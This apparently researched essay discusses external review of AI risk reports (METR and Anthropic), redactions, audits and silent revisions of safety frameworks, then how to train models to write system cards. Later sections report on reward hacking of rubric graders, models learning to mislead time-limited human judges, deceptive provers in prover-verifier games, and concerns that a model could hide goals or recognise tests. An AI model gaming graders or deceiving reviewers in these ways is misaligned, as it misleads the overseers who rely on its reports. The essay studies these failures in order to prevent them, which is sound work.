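In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report was a rehearsal for more capable models, and no release depended on it. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both reviewed it. Bowman and colleagues name Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger for the Anthropic team.

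METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had three significant objections. First, Anthropic had argued that a deceptive Opus 4 would probably reveal itself in its written reasoning, but METR thought hiding a goal might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. Second, the model might also recognise tests without writing that down, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. Third, Anthropic had judged some kinds of sabotage too complex for the model without showing how hard they would be, given the precautions the company actually took.

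METR still thought the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. That reason gets weaker with each new model, so nobody should repeat METR's conclusion for a later model without including the objections.

The review also changed the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic resolved more than the drop in the counts shows. Outsiders know this because METR counted the issues in both versions.

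### One missing answer out of sixteen

METR's later reviews give an example of an error that only someone with access to private evidence could find. In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. In its February risk report, the company wrote that "none of the participants believed" that the model met this threshold.

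| Source | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| February risk report | Nobody believed the model met the threshold |
| Opus 4.6 system card | Five people first gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them |
| Anthropic's correspondence with METR | One of the five never directly answered the question |

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a separate report on Opus 4.6, METR had already objected that a similar sentence somewhat overstated the results. Three of the five had called the replacement likely, and two had thought it already possible. METR learned about the missing answer during its next review. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests a more accurate version: after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer.

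A claim checker that compared Anthropic's sentence with a record of "0 of 16" would have passed it. The survey was weak evidence in any case, because its lowest option was "<50% chance". Even sixteen identical answers would have been compatible with a risk of 1% or 49%.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this mainly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It did not think the report's evidence was adequate. A developer should have reviewers sign off on the conclusion and the argument separately, because a reader who sees only "METR agrees" will assume that both are sound.

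By November 2026, METR had also disagreed in part with a verdict in Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Reading around a redaction

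Anthropic said it removed text from the pilot report because some of it could help people misuse models and some was too commercially sensitive to justify publishing. The Stress-Testing team and METR saw the missing text, and Anthropic asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. METR considered how much was missing, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the balance between secrecy and transparency was reasonable, and whether the missing text mattered to any of its disagreements. It found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. Anthropic later promised a similar process for its report on Mythos Preview.

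One set of redactions did matter to METR's assessment, including an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. METR recommended that Anthropic at least describe what it had withheld, and the company did. Readers of the final report therefore know that the estimate exists and that METR relied on it. But METR could not directly verify the estimate and had to trust Anthropic, so readers have to trust both.

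An outside reviewer who reads the full text can tell readers where text was redacted, what kind of information was removed and whether it affects the conclusion. The reviewer can also point out when the stated reason for a redaction is misleading. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic attributed four of five redactions to intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside.

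Readers still can't repeat the reasoning if most of the evidence is missing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A reader who suspects the true figure is 1.5 or 3 has little evidence to check it against. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much is missing.

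The public version needs its own check after redaction, because removing a caveat can make the sentence before it misleading. Redactions can also fail. Suppose a developer withholds one of four scores, but a model-written summary still gives their average as 0.60. If the published scores are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, anyone can recover the fourth:

4 × 0.60 − (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.65) = 0.70

Readers should also find out whether the developer could have blocked the review. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in spring 2026, but it let METR say publicly that they were under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, participating companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information. METR mentioned redactions in that report only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions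 about risk.

The terms improved in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and model architecture details. The heavily redacted November assessment does not show how this arrangement works in practice, because it came from an earlier, separate project. Neither does *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal August report and was still subject to a veto.

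### From invited reviews to audits

METR reviewed these reports at Anthropic's invitation. thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could also request an external review of the August risk report but had not done so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system, in which auditors would use private information to verify developers' safety and security claims and would examine the whole company as well as individual models.

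Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can justify. At Level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The researchers call Level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At Level 2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

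Depending on the level, auditors might need access to staff, model internals, training processes and records of how the company allocates computing power. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share. If the developer supplied the AI, auditors would need to test it for omissions, just as staff would test a model reviewer.

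Payment is another difficulty, since an auditor whose income depends on the company may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, follow standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Several of these authors work at METR or other organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in how this field develops. METR takes no payment for its work, but NDTV reports that developers give it model access and usage credits.

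Illinois is due to require outside audits under SB 315 from 2028. How much the public learns from them will depend largely on the auditors' access, their independence and what they are allowed to publish.

### Corrections that readers can find

A card can become wrong after release because someone finds an error, a new test changes its conclusions or the developer changes a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The same rule would suit system cards. For example, if Anthropic revised its assessment of Mythos Preview, it should attach a notice to the Opus 4.8 card, which relies on that assessment.

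Under a sound correction policy, the developer keeps a dated changelog that gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason, and archives every version at a permanent address. When a conclusion changes, the developer also tells customers, regulators and outside reviewers directly, because few people will reread a 250-page document to look for changes.

METR keeps two versions of its spring 2026 reviews, one of the text it first received and one that reflects Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first, which preserves the record of what was wrong. But METR wrote the updated review of the February risk report before Anthropic had published its changes, and dropped the objection about the missing survey answer because it expected a correction. Until that correction appears, the updated review omits an objection that still applies to the public text.

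There is no comparable study of corrections to system cards, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how well developers disclose changes to their safety frameworks, the standing policies on which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do about them. Zhu collected 43 versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how binding it was. The eight revisions for which developers had published some account contained 392 material changes.

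| What readers could learn from the developer's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only which commitment or type of commitment was involved | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu calls the share of undisclosed changes the silent revision rate. A strict version counts the last two rows and a lenient version only the last:

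strict rate = (134 + 118) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

In one revision, Google DeepMind removed a number from a threshold for AI-driven research. The old text gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the new text refers only to "historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to about 48% when the 173 new commitments are included. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022 for this difference, but the test treats every change as independent, and changes within one revision are related. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way,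 a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the finding is suggestive but not firm.

Longer announcements did little to reduce the number of unreported changes. A redline, which marks every insertion and deletion, worked better. Zhu fully traced one revision for which Anthropic had published a redline, and it showed all five material changes. Readers who had only the company's changelog and version history would have missed two of the five on the strict measure. A redline doesn't show which edits matter, so a system card also needs a short list of the changes that affect a result or conclusion. Software can produce the redline, and a model could draft the list for a person to confirm.

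Readers need archived versions to check a changelog against the old text. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label or web address, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Anthropic's compliance framework had a changelog covering four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three.

These rates don't apply to system cards, which Zhu left out because they describe one point in time. The coding also needs independent confirmation, because Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and only Zhu coded the changes by hand. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether an account fully or only partly announced a change, which affects the strict rate more than the lenient one.

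### Saying what the model wrote

Readers of a model-written card should be able to learn which parts a model drafted, from what records, and who checked them. An invented example for a card with 600 claims could read:

> A language model drafted Sections 3.2 to 3.9 from 212 evidence records that staff closed on 2 August. People wrote the risk verdicts and the executive summary. Ana Ruiz checked all 150 claims about risks, safeguards and safety comparisons against their records, along with 100 chosen at random from the other 450. She corrected four errors and the sentences that depended on them. Ben Cole read 20 raw transcripts to check the records. Nobody checked the remaining 350 claims by hand.

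The last sentence may be the hardest to get a company's lawyers to approve, but it is also one of the most useful because it shows an outside reviewer where to look. Some staff who work on weapons risks may have good reason not to be named. The card could instead give their role, and the developer could give their name to a regulator or auditor.

Zhu's paper includes a statement of this kind. It usefully names three Claude models, lists their tasks and says that they suggested edits to text the author had written. But it also says that the author "reviewed every model output critically before use", which makes the checking sound more thorough than it was. In the methods section, Zhu describes accepting 466 of the first 710 coded rows after spot-checking 45 of them and changing one. At that rate, about ten of the 466 would have needed a change. Zhu later re-examined 249 rows on which the models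 disagreed, which may have caught some of these.

A disclosure statement can easily become that kind of assurance. "AI tools assisted with drafting, and our experts reviewed all content" could go into every card a developer publishes, as the passage about Anthropic's web crawler does. Regular readers would soon skip it. Developers also have a reason to be vague, because a company that admits to 350 unchecked claims may look worse than a rival that says nothing, even if the rival checked fewer claims. No known study has tested whether such statements make system cards more accurate or change how people use them.

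The statement is still worth including if it contains facts that have to change with each card, such as the number of records, the claims checked and the errors found. It also needs an occasional test. For example, an outside reviewer could pick ten claims that Ana Ruiz signed for and ask her for the record behind each one.

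## Training a model to write better safety documents

No published work seems to train a model on system cards, though a laboratory may have trained a model to write them without announcing it. The nearest resources are examples that could teach a model to write the shorter model cards. For this purpose, *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) offers answers to twenty standard questions about each model. CardBench and MetaGAI could supply thousands more examples.

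The evidence has to come from other kinds of long answer, such as medical advice, research reports and explanations of factual topics. Like system cards, these answers can't be graded with an answer key alone. But their facts are mostly public, and the model isn't describing its own developer's product, so training could easily work less well on system cards.

### What each stage of training adds

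The cheapest way to get better drafts is to give a model better instructions and a few good examples. A developer can also fine-tune the model on past cards, adjusting its weights until it imitates them, or train it on editors' corrections to earlier drafts. The most expensive option is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several drafts, a grader scores them, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

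In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) measured three of these stages, but not editors' corrections. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to search for sources and write research reports with citations, then averaged its scores on four benchmarks.

| Stage | Average score | Computing time for the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and search tools only | 31.9 | None |
| Fine-tuning on 16,000 examples by GPT-5 | 53.9 | 136 GPU hours |
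| Reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 27,000 GPU hours |

Reinforcement learning took about 200 times as much computing time as fine-tuning and added about half as many points. The 136 hours don't include the computing time GPT-5 used to write the examples.

A better set-up can improve results as much as training. GPT-5 averaged 51.3 with the search tools that Shao and colleagues built and 65.8 with a different search system, though parts of the second average rest on samples of 100 questions. A laboratory would start from a model much stronger than Qwen3-8B, so it should test how well that model writes with instructions and well-organised evidence records before training it.

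Instructions are also the easiest thing to change. If a risk threshold changes, staff can edit a paragraph the same day. The examples should be chosen carefully, because the model will copy their pattern. At least one should report a bad result and another should report no finding, or the model may default to reporting good news.

### What old cards would teach

Fine-tuning on past cards should teach a model the developer's conventions quickly. Shao and colleagues got substantial gains on long reports from about 800 examples, 5% of their total, and using more than half added little. A developer could perhaps collect that many by splitting its past cards into separate entries for each test.

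The model would learn the faults of those cards just as readily, such as leaving out sample questions and how the developer paid outside testers. Developers usually publish a card only when they release a system, so the training set would contain almost no verdicts against release.

Each training example should therefore pair a passage with the evidence records behind it. A model trained on "Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58" without a record may learn to produce numbers that only look right. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may have made models invent more. Staff should also use the corrected text of each card and fix any captions that the corrections missed. For older cards, reconstructing the records would probably cost more than the training.

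The way staff choose examples also matters, because selecting for accuracy alone can teach a model to say less. Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each question and fine-tuned it on the most accurate one. The share of its claims that a checker could support rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that imitation worked less well than reinforcement learning in medicine. A model fine-tuned on experts' answers scored 20.4% on held-out questions from HealthBench, a test of medical advice with grading criteria written by physicians. The best version trained with rewards for meeting such criteria scored 35.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the second model because its training resembled the test, whereas experts who write good advice aren't necessarily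 trying to satisfy a list of criteria.

### Learning from editors' corrections

When an editor corrects a draft, the developer gets a pair of texts, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train a model on such pairs. It minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(*β* [log(π(*c*)/π₀(*c*)) − log(π(*r*)/π₀(*r*))])

Here *c* is the chosen text and *r* the rejected one. π is the probability the model assigns to a text, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. When training starts, the two ratios are equal, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. It falls as the model comes to favour the corrected text over the rejected one.

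The formula doesn't include the editor's reason for a change. If editors mostly delete unsupported claims, the corrected text will usually be shorter, and the model may just learn to write less. Chen and colleagues guarded against this when they built 3,700 pairs with an automatic fact-checker. They used a pair only if the two answers were within about 10% of each other in length and differed in accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

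After Chen and colleagues trained their model on these pairs with DPO, its accuracy reached 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Their best reinforcement learning model had about the same accuracy and a win rate of 54.4%. They had rewarded that model for relevance but ignored relevance when choosing the DPO pairs, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods. When they used reinforcement learning with accuracy as the only reward, the win rate was 43.5%, much closer to the DPO result.

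Real editors would care about relevance, so their corrections might work better than these pairs. But they also make changes that a developer shouldn't want a model to learn. For example, a lawyer may soften a sentence, or a communications team may move a setback further down the page. Editors could label each change as correcting a fact, adding missing information, improving clarity or changing the tone, and the developer could leave the tone changes out of training. No study in this area appears to have tested editors' corrections to safety documents.

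### Rewarding drafts that meet a list of criteria

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge model then checked 16 answers from the model in training. In one version of the method, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

reward = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* ÷ Σ *wⱼ*

Each *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *wⱼ* is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In a second version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall mark. This version did better than the first, with a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over a plain 1-to-10 rating.

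Criteria based on a reference answer worked best. They led to a score of 35.9% on the held-out medical questions, compared with 34.8% for criteria that people had written and 32.0% for criteria written without a reference answer. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than lists tailored to each question. For a system card, staff could have a model write the criteria for each section from the evidence records and the list of required findings.

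Shao and colleagues let the criteria change during training. Before training starts, a model searches for relevant documents and writes initial criteria, which are used throughout. At each step, a model compares several new reports and adds criteria that reward strengths the list doesn't cover and penalise bad habits. For example, a new criterion can penalise copying sources word for word, which can make a report's citations look precise. The software then drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, since it can't separate good reports from bad ones.

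This pruning would be dangerous for a system card. If every draft omitted the sandbox incident, all of them would fail the criterion for reporting it, and the software would delete that criterion. Criteria for required findings therefore belong on the permanent list. Even then, the model can't learn from this criterion until at least one draft mentions the incident, so staff may have to write the first example themselves.

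The changing criteria raised the average score by up to two points. The choice of initial criteria mattered about as much. In a shorter experiment with fixed criteria, Shao and colleagues started from a model that averaged 54.7. Criteria based on a search raised the average to 56.7. A single general prompt for all questions raised it only to 54.8, because scores improved on one benchmark and fell on the other three. "Write a clear and candid system card" is similarly general, so it would probably be a poor reward.

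Some criteria, such as whether a number matches its record, don't need a judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this field, describes research in which combining exact checks with rubric scores worked better than using either alone.

### Why accuracy alone picks the worse draft

Suppose the developer requires a section to report 10 findings. Draft A covers all 10 and makes 40 claims, 38 of which the records support. Draft B covers only seven and makes 12 claims, all supported. If the reward measures only accuracy, B scores higher, at 1.00 to A's 0.95.

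The harmonic mean combines accuracy and coverage in a way that stops a high score on one from making up for a low score on the other:

reward = 2 × accuracy × coverage ÷ (accuracy + coverage)

A: 2 × 0.95 × 1.00 ÷ 1.95 ≈ 0.97

B: 2 × 1.00 × 0.70 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 0.82

The choice of reward matters more than the small difference in accuracy suggests. GRPO, a common training method, compares each draft with others written for the same task by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. With only two drafts, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards are. Under the accuracy reward, training would push the model away from Draft A as hard as if half of A's claims had been false.

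Chen and colleagues' experiments show what different rewards do in practice. Their full formula was:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise, and *λ* and *μ* set the weights for detail and relevance. The researchers trained versions of the model with different weights and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

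| What the reward included | Accuracy | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

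Readers would least like the model that had the best accuracy and gave more detail than the original, because it filled its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model's answer to a question about a man named Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that the model had little other information about him, and then listed facts about immigration law.

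Chen and colleagues used a crude measure of completeness, the number of supported claims, because nobody can list every relevant fact about an open question. A developer can use its list of required findings instead. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close to this approach by preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training and penalising excessive length.

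The harmonic mean still weights all findings equally. A draft with no false claims that omitted only the sandbox incident would have a coverage of 0.9 and score 0.95, just behind Draft A. A sensible rule would give no reward to a draft that omits a severe finding or contains a severe error, and would score all other drafts by the harmonic mean.

### How a model learns to please the grader

Each of these rewards only approximates what the developer wants. A model trained on one for long enough tends to find ways to raise the score without improving the text, which researchers call reward hacking.

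Writing vague claims is an obvious way for the model to raise its reward without correcting its errors. Draft A has two unsupported claims. The model could correct them or replace both with statements like "the model performed well across a range of conditions". If the checker accepts these statements, either change raises accuracy to 40 out of 40 and the reward to 1.00. To prevent this, the checker could try to identify what value in the record would make each claim false, and give no credit if there isn't one.

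Padding Draft A with 40 trivial facts would also raise its reward, from 0.974 to 0.987. Counting only claims that bear on a required finding would remove this gain.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studied the extent of reward hacking in medicine and science. The researchers trained models with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies also graded the answers, but their scores weren't used in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training grader that all three outside graders rejected.

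With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. *Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini both to supply rewards and to grade the finished models. Some of the improvement it reports may therefore come from models learning to score well with GPT-4o-mini in particular, although the gap between training methods is large enough that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

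The graders made three kinds of mistakes about equally often, and each can also occur when grading a system card. A grader may pass a draft that meets only part of a requirement, such as one that gives a score but not the number of runs when the criterion asks for both. It may treat something as stated when the text only implies it. Or it may accept a paragraph on the right topic that never makes the required point, such as a general discussion of sandbox security that leaves out the incident. Splitting long criteria into single requirements should help with the first kind of mistake.

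A stronger grader didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical test with the stronger grader, the three outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

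Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that lopsided criteria caused the decline, though their data can't prove it. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. System cards could have the same problem, because standards such as STREAM mostly cover what a document should state. A reward based on STREAM would need extra criteria for what the text must avoid, including comparisons without a baseline and conclusions that go beyond the test.

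### Stopping before the text gets worse

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial remedy. The method randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

They checked progress every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another developer. In science, that judge's score for the normally trained model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell 21.5 points by step 600, even as the model's score from the training judge improved. Removing half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points, but the model trained this way averaged only 57.4% late in training, about ten points below the normally trained model's peak. A developer would have gained more by stopping normal training near step 200.

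Stopping training in time requires a judge whose scores the model hasn't been trained to raise. Yang and colleagues used one that cost 20 times as much as the training judge, but only for occasional checks. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the criteria. The gap shrank as the model learned the criteria, then stopped shrinking or grew again within 100 steps of the peak in the outside graders' scores.

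Randomly removing criteria works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. A system card rubric might have three criteria that check whether the text admits uncertainty. If the software drops each criterion half the time, it drops all three together in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria as a group, which further improved the scores given by the stronger judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the criteria before training begins.

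### Text that persuades people

Using people as graders doesn't avoid the problem. The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a model that predicts people's ratings. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results under time limits.

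In one version of the reading task, people had three minutes to judge each answer. They approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after it was trained, although the answers were hardly more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models had learned to invent or select quotations that supported a wrong answer.

Later work casts doubt on how ordinary this training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute many of the findings to major bugs. According to their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the software cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482. The reward model didn't receive the passage. The model in training usually couldn't find the answer, and the reward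 model couldn't check its response, so a persuasive guess was the best available strategy.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, accuracy rose along with the reward. They had also switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. When they kept those changes but truncated the passages as in the original experiment, accuracy was much lower but didn't fall during training as it originally had. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original decline. They repeated only one of the three settings and none of the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common and that busy people can't check long sources.

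Both sides' arguments support giving the writer and the grader of a system card access to the records, because a writer without them will guess and a grader without them will reward confident guesses. This could happen by accident if staff without clearance graded a section on weapons. The 2024 experiment is still a reasonable warning about that situation, but it is weak evidence that normal training makes models misleading.

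Flattery is a related risk, though no one seems to have measured it in system cards. If the people who ran a test also grade the text about it, they may give higher marks to drafts that call their work rigorous. Training on those grades would then teach the model to praise the developer, even if nobody intended it.

### Training a model to confess

Developers can discourage concealment by rewarding a model separately for its draft and for an account of the draft's faults. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to add a confession after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the researchers rewarded honesty separately from the task, and that the confessions rarely failed to reveal misbehaviour.

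With a system card, the confession could list the claims the writer found hard to support, the records it left out and any result it made less prominent. The writer shouldn't lose reward on the draft for admitting any of this. Training could still discourage confession by accident. If editors reject drafts with long confessions and the developer trains the next model only on accepted drafts, the model will learn to confess less.

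*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights, which the developer switches off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model writes the draft. In either design, a confession can reveal only what the model has detected, so it won't expose a mistake in the records.

### Making claims easy to check

A developer can also train a model directly to write text that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to solve mathematics problems in a way that a small model, the verifier, could check. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In some runs the researchers trained the large model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in others to write wrong ones that it would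 accept. They repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier learned from increasingly convincing wrong solutions.

As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. The improvement is encouraging for system cards because it shows that text written for a small checker can also be easier for people to judge. But the method also produces a model skilled at deceiving readers, which the developer would have to keep under tight control.

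Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define checkability by two conditions. For solutions *z* to a problem *x*, with a verifier *v* that gives a score from 0 to 1:

completeness: if the model's own solution is correct, *v*(*x*, *z*) = 1

soundness: if any solution is wrong, *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0, however well someone argues for it

The original method reduced accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues' checkable model solved about 60% of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee avoided this by training one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The first model was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original method. They acknowledge that the last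 figure may be so low partly because that model couldn't reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

The division would suit a system card. Staff would determine the results and the verdict, and the writer would only make the text easier to check. To train the checker, the developer could give a second writer the same records and have it write false claims that look supported, such as a correct score attached to the wrong model version. The checker would learn to reject these claims, and the honest writer would learn to include details that distinguish its claims from the false ones, such as the model version beside each score.

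Mathematics problems have an answer key, and records can serve the same purpose for a card's claims about numbers and settings. A verdict such as "the remaining risk is low" has no answer key, so training can at most make the argument for it easier to follow. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also points out that most work of this kind uses a verifier only during training or assumes that the checker is correct. Neither approach is safe for a published card, so a developer would also have to keep checking the finished text.

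### How to test a trained writer

The developer should compare the trained model with the same model without that training, given good instructions and examples. If the trained model doesn't do better, the training wasn't worth the expense. The developer should decide in advance what to measure, including accuracy, coverage of unfavourable findings and the number of severe errors. It should also train several copies, because results can vary between runs. Mahmoud and colleagues could afford only one run of each kind.

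Some of the test material has to come from teams and models that the writer hasn't seen. A developer could train on cards up to July 2026, leaving out one team's sections, and test on September's. It should score only new text, since cards repeat many passages. On 47 questions about genetic diseases, a field outside its training, *DR Tulu* supported its claims well with sources, but GPT-5 and Gemini systems got more of the final answers right. Testing on an unfamiliar team's sections matters because a writer might similarly cite that team's records correctly but misunderstand what they show.

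The most important test checks whether the model reports unfavourable results as reliably as favourable ones. Staff would make two copies of each evidence record, insert a favourable result in one and an unfavourable result in the other, and have the model write an entry from each. Suppose they do this for 100 records, and the model includes the favourable result in 97 cases and the unfavourable one in 89. In ten pairs it includes only the favourable result, and in two pairs only the unfavourable one. If the model were equally likely to omit either kind of result, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The developer should also compare where the two results appear in the entries and how strongly they are worded.

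Staff can use a similar swap to detect flattery. They would attribute the same records to the developer in one copy and to an invented rival in another, then compare the verdicts and adjectives.

The graders for all these tests should include people and models that played no part in training. Chen and colleagues partly did this by using Llama-3.1-8B to judge relevance during training and GPT-4o afterwards, and by running different versions of the fact-checker. But both versions followed the same method, and there was no human check. A system card developer could have specialists grade a sample of entries without telling them which writer produced each one.

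The developer also needs to know whether it would notice reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in the grader and watch for when a model starts to exploit it. For a system card, the planted bias could be a small bonus for praising the company's safety culture. If the praise increases for hundreds of training steps before anyone notices, the developer should improve its monitoring before it trusts a writer trained with the ordinary grader, whose biases nobody has listed.
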